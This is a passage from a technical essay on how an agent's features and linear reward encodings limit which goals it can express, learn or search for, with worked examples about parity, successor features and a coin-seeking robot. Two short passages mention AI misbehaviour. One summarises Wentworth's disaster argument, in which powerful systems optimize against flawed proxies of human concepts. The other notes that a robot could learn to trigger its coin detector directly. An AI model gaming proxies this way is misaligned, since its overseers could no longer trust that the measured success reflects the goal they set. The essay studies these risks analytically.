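This can happen even when the agent's policy receives the exact position, because the agent takes in the reward only in a coarse form. Similarly, a taxi driver may know every street in a city, but if the booking form only has a field for the district, passengers cannot count on reaching their own door.

For the second case, take two features a and b that can each be on or off, with all four combinations equally common. The reward is 1 if exactly one of them is on. The table shows the projection with and without a constant term, a feature that always equals 1.

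| a | b | True reward | Projection with a constant | Projection without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| on | off | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| off | on | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| on | on | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

With a constant, the weights of a and b are both zero, because the average reward is 0.5 whether a is on or off, and likewise for b. The projected reward is then the same everywhere, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action. Without a constant, the best weights are 1/3 for each feature. This is worse, because the agent then aims for the combination with both on, where the true reward is 0.

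The features determine this reward completely, since a table with four rows would give it without error. The loss comes from the linear readout, the weighted sum that turns features into a score. Goal C, an odd number of marks, has the same pattern with four marks instead of two. With position 4, the loss comes from the features, because they take the same values at positions 3 and 4 and no readout could separate the two.

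As with probes, a tester can tell these cases apart by fitting the reward with a weighted sum of the features and then with an unrestricted rule. For the reward at position 4, both fits explain a third of the variation in reward. For "exactly one", the weighted sum explains none of the variation, while the unrestricted rule explains all of it. The features lose the variation that the unrestricted rule cannot explain, and the readout loses the variation that only the unrestricted rule can explain.

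### Learning the features from the environment

Successor features do not specify how to choose the features φ, and that choice determines which rewards the agent can optimize. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, replaced hand-picked features with learned ones. Much later work builds on their *forward-backward* method, which trains two networks. Each network outputs a list of d numbers, and a task is encoded as another list of d numbers, z.

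1. The agent explores without a reward and records what happens.
2. Training adjusts the forward network F and the backward network B until the product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) approximates the discounted time that the agent will spend in state s′ if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π_z. This time is measured relative to how common s′ is in the recorded data.
3. The policy π_z picks, in each state, the action with the largest F(s, a, z)·z.
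4. When someone supplies a reward r, the agent computes z = E[r(s)B(s)], an average over the recorded states, and follows π_z.

This works because π_z chooses the action with the highest value under π_z itself, and any policy with this property is optimal. The value of an action is the sum over future states of the reward in each state multiplied by the time spent there. Replacing the time with F·B turns this sum into F(s, a, z)·E[r(s)B(s)], which equals F(s, a, z)·z, the quantity π_z maximizes.

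In a finite environment, the products can match the true times exactly if d exceeds the number of state-action pairs. With a smaller d, they are approximate. Touati and Ollivier prove that if the average error is at most ε, the loss is at most 3ε ÷ (1 − γ) times the largest reward.

The encoding z is still linear in the reward. If a reward is uncorrelated with every component of B, then z = 0, and the agent treats the reward as zero everywhere. This would happen with a reward for "exactly one of a and b" if B consisted of a and b coded as +1 and −1.

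Touati and Ollivier expected a small d to preserve the broad outline of a reward but blur its local detail, because the features that best predict where an agent will be in the long run vary slowly across the environment. They saw this in a four-room maze where only the goal square gave a reward. With d = 25, performance dropped and the agent often stopped right next to the goal, much like the walker that stops at position 3. A map of the agent's values was clearly blurrier at d = 25 than at d = 75. A modest d can still be enough for some large environments. In the video game *Ms. Pacman*, a d of about 100 was enough for an agent using screen images to reach goals among 148 positions.

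Their paper also contains a remedy for the "exactly one" case. If the designers know the reward will depend only on certain features φ, they can train B to take φ as its input. The method then covers every reward that is a function of φ, linear or not. With a and b, B could have one component for each of the four combinations, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional on–off feature.

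### Features that depend on a first rough encoding

Cetin, Touati and Ollivier (2024), in *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting*, went beyond linear encoding. Their *auto-regressive* features come in groups, and the later groups depend on the result of the earlier ones:

z₁ = E[r(s)B₁(s)]

z₂ = E[r(s)B₂(s, z₁)]

and so on, for four or eight groups in their experiments. With the four positions, the first group could be "left half" and "right half". If z₁ places the reward in the right half, the second group can supply a feature that is +1 at position 4 and −1 at position 3. If z₁ places it in the left half, the same slot can separate positions 1 and 2. Three numbers then encode a reward at any single position exactly, which would take a linear encoding four. The agent still cannot represent every possible reward over the four positions, but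 the rewards it can represent now form a curved surface instead of a flat one. Cetin and colleagues prove that two groups are enough, in principle, to reproduce any mapping from rewards to encodings.

They tested spatial precision with a simulated Jaco robot arm, which had to move its gripper to one of eight target points and keep it there. Auto-regressive features raised the score by about 15% over the same agent without them. The comparison agent already used another of their changes, *advantage weighting*, in which the policy imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that the agent estimates to be good. At d = 128, advantage weighting and the related adjustments to training had more than doubled the original method's score.

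The same pattern appears on nine standard locomotion datasets. The original method scored about 201 in total, the version with better training scored 696, and the version that also had auto-regressive features scored 720. (The paper lists the original method's total as 22.3, which is the average of its nine scores.) Cetin and colleagues report that the difference between the last two versions is within the margin of error. Among the agents trained on each dataset with its reward, the best scored 753 and several scored below 700.

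They were surprised that the effect was modest, given how much more the new features can express. They thought this suggested that expressivity was not a key limiting factor in the environments they tested, perhaps because the training data covered too little or the environments were simple. The results for walking, running and reaching are consistent with this reading, since better training recovered far more than better features did. However, none of the environments had noise, and a reward such as "exactly one of two", which a linear encoding can lose entirely, might give a very different result.

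### Three sources of error

Di Ventura and colleagues bring the known guarantees for such methods into a common form:

loss ≤ C₁ × inference error + C₂ × reward error + C₃ × approximation error

*Inference error* arises when the agent cannot fully work out the best policy from its representation. For example, an agent that compares twenty stored policies may have none that suits the new reward. *Reward error* is the gap between the true reward and its encoded version. *Approximation error* comes from networks that have learned their targets imperfectly.

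For successor features, the reward term in the bound is

2 ÷ (1 − γ) × the largest gap between true and projected reward in any state

In the example with position 4, the largest gap is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, so this term is 2 ÷ 0.1 × 0.5 = 10. An agent can collect at most 10 in total, so the bound does not rule out losing everything, and an agent that stops at position 3 does lose everything. But a larger gap can be harmless. Suppose the rewards at the four positions are −10, 0, 1 and 1. They project to −5, −5, 1 and 1, with a largest gap of 5, and the term rises to 100. The agent loses nothing, because under either reward it should walk to the right half and stay there. The gap shows where a loss might arise, but measuring the loss requires letting the agent act and adding up the true reward.

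To see the three errors separately, Di Ventura and colleagues used a four-room grid of 104 states, small enough to compute every quantity exactly. The two methods with successor features used blocks of neighbouring squares as features, so more features meant smaller blocks.

| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with stored policies | rises as features are added | falls to zero as blocks shrink | smallest |
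| Universal successor features | none | falls to zero as blocks shrink | markedly larger |
| Forward-backward | falls as d grows, but is the largest part | none | markedly larger |

The total error was similar for all three methods, so each mostly traded one kind of error for another. With stored policies, for example, finer features can express more rewards, but the same few policies then have to cover a larger space of possible tasks, so the policy nearest to a given task tends to be further from it.

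The forward-backward method can still blur rewards, even though the analysis assigns it zero reward error. It gets a zero because it makes no separate assumption that rewards are weighted sums of given features. If d is too small, the product F·B is an inaccurate estimate of how much time the agent will spend in each state, and the analysis counts this as inference error. Di Ventura and colleagues describe the two errors as closely related, and an agent that stops one square short of its goal loses the same reward whichever error it is attributed to.

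With the features and the linear readout fixed, the reward error stays the same however long the agent trains. Storing more policies can reduce the inference error of the first method, and longer training or more data can reduce the approximation error.

Some methods encode the reward without a linear projection. Functional Reward Encoding, from 2024, gives a network a sample of states with their rewards, and the network outputs z. The network could in principle learn to recognize "exactly one". But any short code must give some different rewards the same z, and the agent then behaves identically for all of them, just as it does for different situations that fall in the same coarse cell.

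#### A poor choice among good policies

An agent may also contain a good policy for a reward and fail to select it. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, cite recent evidence that the z from the standard formula is often far from the best available, because errors in training steer it to a poor region. Their method starts from that z and adjusts it in small steps to raise an estimate of the true reward the agent would earn. The estimate uses only recorded data and gives each recorded state s a weight

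(1 − γ) W_z·B(s)

where W_z is the average of F over starting states. The weight approximates how much more often the policy π_z would visit the state than the recorded behaviour did. Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier methods in imitating human motion, in continuous control and in tasks with long horizons.

We should not expect this search to recover detail that the projection removed. Multiplying the weight by the reward and averaging over the data gives (1 − γ) W_z·E[r(s)B(s)], which depends on the reward only through E[r(s)B(s)], the same summary as before. The adjustments that keep the weights positive and within bounds make the result depend on slightly more information about the reward, but they were not designed to restore lost detail. If an agent improves a lot under such a search, the fault was probably in how it chose a policy rather than in its features.

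### Training on the true reward afterwards

If the rules allow further training, the agent can learn what the projection left out. Touati and Ollivier suggest adding a correction to the agent's estimate of value:

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z)·z + q(s, a)

The correction q starts at zero, and ordinary Q-learning on observed rewards then adjusts it. The correction has to account for the *residual*, which is the true reward minus its projection. With the reward at position 4, the residual is −0.5 at position 3, +0.5 at position 4 and 0 elsewhere. For the policy that stops at position 3, the residual is worth −4.05, which lowers the estimate from 4.05 to the true value of 0. For the policy that goes on to position 4, the residual is worth 3.24, which raises the estimate from 4.05 to the true value of 7.29.

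This removes the shortfall only if q receives an input that distinguishes positions 3 and 4. A correction computed from "left half" and "right half" would fail in the same way as the original features. For "exactly one of a and b", q can use the existing features if it isn't limited to weighted sums. But the residual is then the whole reward apart from a constant, so the agent's earlier training does little to help it learn the reward.

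Adapting in this way gives up the advantage of zero-shot learning, because the agent needs fresh observations of the true reward for every new goal. It usually also has to try actions in the environment while it still acts badly. Asadulaev and colleagues describe two such methods from 2025, ReLA and LoLA, and both need these trials. ReLA learns the value of the residual reward, much as q does, but uses it to search for a better z. It therefore selects among the policies the agent already has, and can close the gap only if one of them suits the true reward. Training that can change the policy itself avoids this restriction but has more to learn.

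### When one set of features can express another

Each projection so far concerned a single reward. If a person might want many different things, it is more useful to know whether the system's features can express everything that the person's features can. Lang and Forré (2025) give a condition for this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*.

They assume that a person judges a course of action ξ by a list of features λ(ξ), which records how strongly each one is present. The person's score is a weighted sum R·λ(ξ), where R contains the weights. The system has its own list, λ̂(ξ). A *linear ontology translation* is a single matrix Ψ that turns the system's list into the person's for every possible course of action:

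Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ)

If such a matrix exists, anyone can convert the person's weights into weights for the system, because

R·λ(ξ) = R·Ψλ̂(ξ) = (ΨᵀR)·λ̂(ξ)

where Ψᵀ is Ψ with its rows and columns exchanged. The system can then express every goal of this form without error. If the person might hold any weights at all, the condition is also necessary. To learn the weights from a person's judgements, the same matrix must in addition translate the features that the person believes to be present, which may differ from the real ones.

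Suppose the person thinks in halves and the system has one feature for each of the four positions. The translation adds up the positions in each half:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right half | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the person gives the right half a weight of 1 and the left half 0, the system's weights are 0, 0, 1 and 1. No translation exists in the opposite direction, because a system that has only the halves assigns the same list to positions 3 and 4, and a matrix cannot turn one list into two different ones.

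"Exactly one of a and b" has no linear translation either, although every combination has its own list. Add the lists for "neither" and "both": (0, 0) + (1, 1) = (1, 1). The lists for "only a" and "only b" have the same sum: (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). A matrix turns equal sums into equal sums, but the person's feature adds up to 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second. If the system gains a further feature, "both on", a translation becomes possible:

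exactly one = a + b − 2 × (both on)

Lang and Forré work through a larger example with a hand and a button, each in one square of a two-by-two grid. There are sixteen arrangements, but a person who doesn't care about rotations or reflections distinguishes only three: the hand on the button, beside it, or diagonally across from it. A system that distinguishes all sixteen can express whatever this person wants by giving equal weight to arrangements that the person regards as the same.

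A system may also serve a person without a full translation if the person's goals don't depend on distinctions the system lacks. In the extreme case, a system with a single feature that equals the person's score could express the person's goal perfectly. Lang and Forré note that this doesn't help in practice, because building that feature would require already knowing the goal.

In a real network, a tester can look for an approximate translation by training one linear probe for each of the person's features. Each probe's weights form one row of Ψ. A probe's error affects the score in proportion to the weight the person's goal gives that feature, so an error of 0.1 on a feature with weight 20 puts the score off by 2. A small average error across the probes can therefore hide a large error on the feature the person cares about most.

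## Judging a goal that takes a long combination of features to express

Sometimes a system's features settle whether an outcome is good, but only when the system combines many of them. The cell score then equals the full score, so any shortfall comes from cost. Knowing that the rule is long still tells its owner little about what the system will find difficult, because there are four separate costs:

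- The cost of *stating* a goal is the length of the rule, written in terms of the system's features.
- The cost of *evaluating* it is the number of steps it takes to apply the rule to one outcome.
- The cost of *searching* is the work of finding a good outcome among the possible ones.
- The cost of *learning* is the examples and training that the system needs to acquire the rule when nobody writes it down.

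A goal can be cheap in most of these ways and ruinously expensive in another.

| Goal | What is expensive | What is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| air at 20 °C, judged from the motion of its molecules | evaluating | stating: the rule is an average |
| two primes whose product is a given 600-digit number | searching | evaluating: one multiplication |
| the right phone number for any resident of a town of 100,000 | stating: 100,000 entries | evaluating: one lookup |
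| an odd number of marks | learning, for the usual training methods | stating and evaluating |

The temperature of air is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules as they move from place to place, so the rule fits on one line. But a litre of air at 20 °C contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A machine that could read a billion of them per second would need about 800,000 years to apply the rule exactly. An approximate answer takes far less time, since a random sample of a million molecules usually gives the temperature to within half a degree.

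A tester can separate the difficulties by removing them one at a time. If the system succeeds once someone gives it the rule in a usable form, it had failed to learn the rule. If it still fails, the tester can present single outcomes and ask whether each is good. If the system judges them correctly but cannot produce a good one, the problem is searching, and if it misjudges them, the problem is evaluating. If the rule is too long for the system to store, the problem is stating it.

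### Goal C with four marks and with twenty

The robot with goal C seeks a box with an odd number of marks, and it registers every mark. The most direct way to state this goal is to list every acceptable combination. With four possible marks, the list has 8 entries, and with twenty it has 2¹⁹ = 524,288. We can't shorten the list with entries that ignore a mark, because adding or removing any mark makes an acceptable box unacceptable.

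A much shorter rule uses "exclusive or", an operation on two yes-or-no values that gives "yes" when exactly one of them is "yes". The robot applies it to marks 1 and 2, then to the result and mark 3, and so on. The final result is "yes" exactly when the number of marks present is odd. This takes 3 operations for four marks and 19 for twenty. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) gives another compact form. Because the answer depends only on how many marks are present, a small network with one hidden layer can compute it from a count, using 5 units for four marks and 21 for twenty.

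A robot that is free to choose its box needs to store even less. It can store a single good case, "mark 1 and no other", and inspect boxes until one fits. It then succeeds every time and achieves the full 1 bit of optimization without storing the rule, but it has to search longer. With twenty marks, only one box in 1,048,576 fits, so the robot inspects about a million boxes on average, whereas a robot with the whole rule inspects two. A robot that stores 1,024 good cases inspects about 1,024.

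A robot that must accept or reject every box has no such shortcut. If it knows half of the list and rejects everything else, it judges 75% of boxes correctly. If it uses the short rule but leaves out one mark, it is right only 50% of the time, the same as flipping a coin. Unreliable steps are nearly as damaging. If each of the 19 operations independently gives the wrong answer with probability e, the final answer is right with probability

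(1 + (1 − 2e)¹⁹) ÷ 2

which is 84% when e is 1% and 57% when e is 5%.

### Description length and the choice of vocabulary

Goal C would need no composition at all if the robot had the feature P, "an odd number of marks is present". A theorem from the mathematics of computation limits how much such a change of vocabulary can matter. The *description length* of an object x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces x in a given programming language. For a goal, x can be the complete table of scores, with one entry for each kind of outcome. Let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the lengths in two languages U and V, each general enough to run any program. The *invariance theorem* says that

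|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. To prove it, take the shortest program for x in V and put in front of it an interpreter, a program in U that can run any program written in V. The combination is a program for x in U, so changing languages adds at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, which differ by at most a fixed number of bits on every object.

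With twenty marks, replacing the feature "mark 20 is present" with P removes goal C's 19 operations and adds 19 to the goal "mark 20 is present". Every other goal grows by at most about 19 operations, because the robot can work out mark 20 once and reuse the result. A bare list of cases cannot store intermediate results, so this limit does not apply, and "mark 20 is present" would grow from one entry to 524,288.

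According to the lecture notes, the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough objects. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reports that Kolmogorov supposed description lengths in reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. But unreasonable languages are easy to construct. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes one that behaves like an ordinary language except that one very short program runs a long program chosen by the designer. Any object therefore has a short description in some language, and *LT^2C^2* (2013) describes the choice of language as a fundamental problem for short sequences.

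A particular goal, like a short sequence, has a fixed size, so the constant never becomes negligible beside it. A few hundred extra bits take up less space than this sentence, so they make no practical difference to storage. But they make search much harder, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs. A blind search for a program 100 bits longer has to go through about 10³⁰ times as many candidates. The theorem also places no limit on how long the shortest program takes to run.

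The guarantee is even weaker for a system that acts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the language adds only a constant number of errors when an ideal learner only predicts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that no such theorem is known for AIXI, the theoretical agent mentioned earlier, and that a bad choice of language can make it misbehave drastically. A predictor sees what happened regardless of what it predicted, but an agent that wrongly expects an action to be disastrous may never try it, and so never find out that it was wrong.

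### How subroutines shorten a search

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that improves its own vocabulary. It writes programs to fit a few examples, such as several lists of numbers alongside the same lists in order. Because it learns by searching for a program, its costs of learning and searching largely coincide. It works in repeated cycles:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks.
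2. It looks for fragments that the successful programs have in common, and adds the most useful ones to its library as new functions.
3. It trains a neural network to guess which functions a task will need, using solved tasks and random programs built from the library.

The difficulty of the search is roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the size of the program and breadth is the number of functions worth considering at each point. For example, a program of 32 function calls with 10 candidates for each call has 10³² possibilities. If a larger library raises the candidates to 30 but shortens the program to 5 calls, there are about 24 million. Adding library functions reduces depth but increases breadth, and the neural network then reduces breadth.

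DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then to find its largest number, then its nth largest, and finally to sort it by taking the nth largest for n = 1, 2, 3, .... The sorting program has 5 calls, and after six cycles the system found it in less than 10 minutes of search. Ellis and colleagues rewrote it using only the functions the system had started with, which took 32 calls, and they estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find that version. Both programs do the same thing, so the system could already express sorting before it learned the intermediate functions, which made the program short enough to find.

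The estimate concerns that particular program, and a shorter way to sort with the original functions may exist. Tests on text editing give a more direct comparison. On 108 problems from a 2017 competition, with 10 minutes for each, Ellis and colleagues found that the system solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, and its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. In every area they compared, the full system also solved more test problems than versions without either the library or the neural network. In drawing and in building towers of blocks, it solved nearly all the problems, while no alternative got past 60%.

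DreamCoder needed easier tasks to learn from. With only the sorting task, it would have had no successful programs to take fragments from. A goal that takes a long combination of features to express is therefore much more accessible if parts of that combination are useful for simpler goals the system also pursues.

### Why networks struggle to learn odd and even

Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the average error fastest. This works poorly for goals like C. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah tested it on *parity*, whether a number is odd or even. In terms of marks, they picked a random subset of the d marks and labelled each input by whether it had an odd or even number of the marks in that subset. Their network had 10d hidden units, enough to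 express every such rule. But its accuracy fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 it was no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

The reason is that any two different subsets give the same label for exactly half of all inputs, so a partly correct guess is no closer to the right answer than a completely wrong one. There are 2ᵈ possible subsets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the variance of the gradient from one subset to another is at most

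G² ÷ 2ᵈ

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For d = 30, the divisor is about a billion. The gradient is then almost the same whichever subset is correct, so following it does little to find the right one. The bound applies to any network architecture.

This argument is about an unknown subset, but goal C always uses every mark, and a designer who knows that can choose a network that suits the goal. Shoshani and Shamir therefore studied fixed parities, including the one over all marks, in ordinary networks with one hidden layer and the usual random starting weights. They proved that gradient descent with small random disturbances needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of marks in the parity. For a run of a million steps, the proof guarantees failure only for parities of about 250 marks or more. For smaller parities, the evidence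 is their report that, in practice, the parity over all marks is no easier to learn than others.

The examples contain plenty of information, so the difficulty comes from the method of learning. Each labelled box gives an equation with one unknown per mark, and the value of each unknown shows whether that mark counts. For twenty marks, solving these equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard schoolbook method, needs about 22 random boxes on average. But the solver must already know that the rule is a parity, and wrong labels can spoil the answer. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient training can also learn parities in a reasonable time if the designer sets the starting weights carefully, without knowing which parity is correct. Shoshani and Shamir regard such networks as contrived, because the starting weights in effect build a general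 computer into the network.

A more practical remedy is to teach the intermediate steps. If a teacher also labels the result of each "exclusive or", goal C with twenty marks becomes 19 small tasks with four cases each. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried something similar with groups of k images. Each image showed a line that sloped up or down, and the network had to work out a parity over the slopes. One network trained for 20,000 rounds on the final answer alone. The other also received the slope of each line, and it did better after only 2,500 rounds. The gap grew rapidly with k, until the first network made no progress.

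Recent theory finds the same advantage for *transformers*, the networks behind current language models, when they write out intermediate steps before answering. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that parity is hard to learn without such steps but can be learned efficiently with them. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) extends the positive result to parity over all the inputs. The model may not need to keep writing out the steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a transformer with log₂ k layers learns a parity over k inputs in log₂ k stages of training. For 16 inputs, that would mean four layers and four stages, although the theorem covers only sufficiently large problems.

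### Learning to combine known skills

Language models can often do each part of a task but fail to combine the parts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 functions that transform strings of text. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could not infer what they did from their names. It learned each function separately, then had further training without seeing the definitions. The researchers tested it on combinations of functions that this further training had not used.

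| Further training | Accuracy on two nested functions | Accuracy on three |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | about 30% |
| imitating correct solutions for the same pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers. Training on pairs helped the model with longer combinations, though it still failed on most of them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which used 24 of the same functions, also found that reinforcement learning after imitation substantially improved accuracy at different depths of composition.

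*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar asymmetry in tasks such as inserting and deleting entries in a list or a search tree. Practice on whole sequences of operations also helped with single operations, but practice on single operations did little for sequences. The gap was widest when the model had to work along several branches and then merge the results. Models that had practised only the separate operations, and performed them almost perfectly, scored near zero on the whole task.

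Even after practice on whole sequences, accuracy still fell as the problems became longer, partly because mistakes accumulate. If a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each step right, it has only a 21% chance of getting 30 steps right in a row.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tried to overcome the shortage of long examples by having a model produce its own. The model solved small problems, a program combined its answers into a label for a larger problem, and the model trained on that label. One task was to find routes through grids of connected rooms. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% averaged 19.4%. If the starting model's mistakes in single rooms were the only source of failure, the averages would be about 96% and 25%. The compounding of these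 mistakes across rooms therefore explains much of the difference between the two models, but not all of the lost accuracy.

The rule that joins the answers can also be wrong. To add 1160 and 2245, the program split them into 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then joined the results to get 33105 instead of 3405. Shin and colleagues filtered out sums that carried a digit across the join, and the model then kept improving and even solved sums of the excluded kind. In another task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol. Joining two strings never produced a correct label when the longest run crossed the join. The model's accuracy on such strings approached zero once that run was three symbols longer than any run in either half.

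The shape of a composition also affects how hard it is to learn. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to combine given numbers into an expression with a target value. The models mastered shallow expressions, which split evenly into two halves, before deep and lopsided ones. Goal C with twenty marks allows both shapes. Adding one mark at a time gives a chain 19 steps deep, while combining the marks in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, gives a tree only 5 steps deep with the same 19 operations. A shallow version is worth looking for before teaching a system a long composition.

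### Could human concepts be too long to translate?

Wentworth's fears about a failure of natural abstraction are partly about length. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* sets out a deliberately oversimplified argument for disaster:

1. People build goal-directed AI systems far more powerful than themselves.
2. These systems think in concepts so alien that no faithful and robust translation of human concepts is possible. For example, the translation might be so long that it wouldn't fit in the system.
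3. Any approximation of human concepts that they use instead eventually fails, because they optimize hard enough to find where it is wrong.

In his milder version, the translation fits but is long, so people would need very high precision to instil it.

The strong version concerns how long a description the goal needs. By the invariance theorem, a translation need be no longer than the human description plus an interpreter for human concepts, but the theorem doesn't establish whether that interpreter would fit in the system. If a system can accurately predict which things people would call "human", it already contains a rule that gives nearly the same answers as the human concept, and that rule must fit because the system is running it. This reply works well for systems that know a great deal about people, but only for the kinds of cases they predict accurately. A rule that fits may still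 take too long to evaluate, as the exact rule for temperature does, and then the system has to use a shortcut.

Step 3 overlooks the possibility that a system that chooses its own outcomes needs only part of the rule. The robot that accepts only "mark 1 and no other" can search as hard as possible without going wrong. Hard optimization is dangerous when a rule accepts some bad outcomes, but not when its only mistake is rejecting some good ones. This helps only if someone can identify a good outcome in advance. People who want a cure for a disease have no example to give the system, so they need a rule that is right about outcomes nobody has seen.

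Wentworth's milder version concerns learning, where a rule's length doesn't determine how precisely it must be learned. A longer rule does take more instruction. Picking out one rule from 2ⁿ equally likely ones takes n bits, and a yes-or-no label supplies at most one, so a translation of a million bits would need at least a million labels. But some long rules still work well when they contain mistakes. With twenty marks, the list for goal C has over half a million entries, but if 1% of them are missing, the robot still judges 99.5% of boxes correctly. The rule with 19 operations is far shorter, and leaving out one mark makes it useless.

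High precision therefore matters most when the parts of a rule depend on each other, as they do in a chain. Wentworth's claim also assumes that human concepts translate into rules of this kind. The experiments on composition make that a reasonable worry, but they used strings, grids and lists, which are very unlike concepts such as "human".

Even if a goal translates into a short combination of features, training may not learn it. Ordinary training can fail to learn a parity function whose rule can be stated in one sentence. This fits Yudkowsky's separate doubt that training can aim an AI at a chosen goal.

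### When a cost becomes a limit

When computing power is fixed, the amount of work a task requires can act as a limit, and some tasks require more computing power than anyone will ever have. How fast the work grows with the number of marks matters more than how much is required now. A computer 1,000 times faster can handle 1,000 times as many marks if the work is proportional to their number, but only ten more if each mark doubles the work. A machine a trillion times faster would cut DreamCoder's 10⁷² years to 10⁶⁰, which makes no practical difference.

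A long combination can also exceed a fixed limit on memory or time. A robot with room for 1,000 entries cannot store a list of 524,288, and a robot that must decide within a second cannot use a rule that takes a minute. Either robot may still do well if it can choose its box, but not if it must sort every box that arrives.

A different method may make a computation practical even when no faster computer could. DreamCoder's library reduced its search to minutes, and labels for the intermediate steps make parity easy to learn. Before treating the required computation as a limit, a tester should therefore give the system more computation and, separately, a useful subroutine or some worked steps. If neither raises the score, the tester should check again whether the features determine the goal at all, because neither would help a robot that cannot see the coin.

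## Pursuing a goal through feedback, instruments or new concepts

A robot that cannot see the coin needs information from somewhere else. The simplest source is an instrument that detects coins, because the robot only has to act on a reading. Feedback on past choices helps only if past boxes are evidence about new ones. Deferring to a person requires someone who has the concept and is available to answer. Learning the concept requires examples or definitions, and a system that can use them.

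### A detector for the coin

Suppose the owner of the robot with goal A gives it a metal detector that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the box contains a coin. The reading is a new feature, so the robot now has 32 cells instead of 16. In the sixteen cells where the detector beeps, 90% of boxes contain a coin, and in the other sixteen only 10% do. If the robot inspects boxes until the detector beeps and takes that box, its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It then achieves

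log₂ (0.9 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits

out of a possible 1 bit.

The robot doesn't need a concept of a coin for this, just as a person doesn't need to know chemistry to use a carbon monoxide alarm. Someone still has to connect the reading to the choice. Labelled examples were useless to the robot before, but now a few are enough to make that connection. If it opens five boxes and goes by the majority, it has a 99% chance of correctly learning whether a beep or silence indicates a coin.

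The same detector is less useful when coins are rare. Let r be the share of boxes with a coin, h the chance of a beep for a box with a coin, and f the chance of a beep for a box without one. A box that sets off the detector contains a coin with probability

rh ÷ (rh + (1 − r)f)

If one box in a hundred contains a coin, the share of boxes the robot brings that contain one is 0.009 ÷ 0.108, or about 8%. The robot now achieves about 3 bits out of a possible 6.6, but most of the boxes it brings are empty.

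The robot can do better by taking several readings. If the errors are independent from one reading to the next, three beeps in a row mean an 88% chance of a coin when coins are rare, and a 99.9% chance in the original stock. Extra effort now improves the result, which it couldn't do without the detector. But if a steel hinge sets off the detector every time, repeating the measurement doesn't remove the error. The reading is still a proxy, so it can fail when conditions change or when the robot finds a way to produce beeps.

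### Feedback on past choices

Now take the detector away. Instead, the owner opens each box the robot brings and tells it whether there was a coin inside. This lets the robot estimate pₖ, the share of boxes in each cell k that contain a coin. Even with perfect estimates, the most it can add to its success rate on new boxes is

largest pₖ − (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q₁₆p₁₆)

where qₖ is how often it picked from cell k before the feedback. For goal A, every pₖ is 1/2, so the gain is zero after any number of boxes. In the warehouse where 90% of boxes with mark 1 contain a coin, the same feedback could raise a robot's success rate from 0.5 to 0.9.

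More generally, let D be the record of past cases and their outcomes, and let x be everything the system registers about a new case. Feedback can help only if, for some new cases,

P(u | x, D) ≠ P(u | x)

and the difference changes which option looks best. Learning how common coins are in the whole stock is not enough, because it changes the estimate for every box equally.

Feedback can meet this condition even if nothing on a box shows whether it holds a coin. Suppose the boxes arrive in large crates, half of which have coins in 90% of their boxes and half in 10%. The robot can tell the crates apart but doesn't know which have more coins. It picks a box at random and is told that it contained a coin. There is now a 90% chance that the box came from a crate with more coins, so another box from the same crate contains a coin with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, an improvement of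 about 0.71 bits over picking at random. A buzzer that sounded after each box with a coin would work as well as a description of the coin.

The timing of the feedback also matters. If the owner opens each box before the choice is final and lets the robot try again, the robot needs two boxes on average to find a coin, and it finds one within four boxes 94% of the time. The owner then acts as a perfect detector. This method works only when a wrong attempt does little harm, so someone gathering wild mushrooms cannot use it to find out which ones are poisonous.

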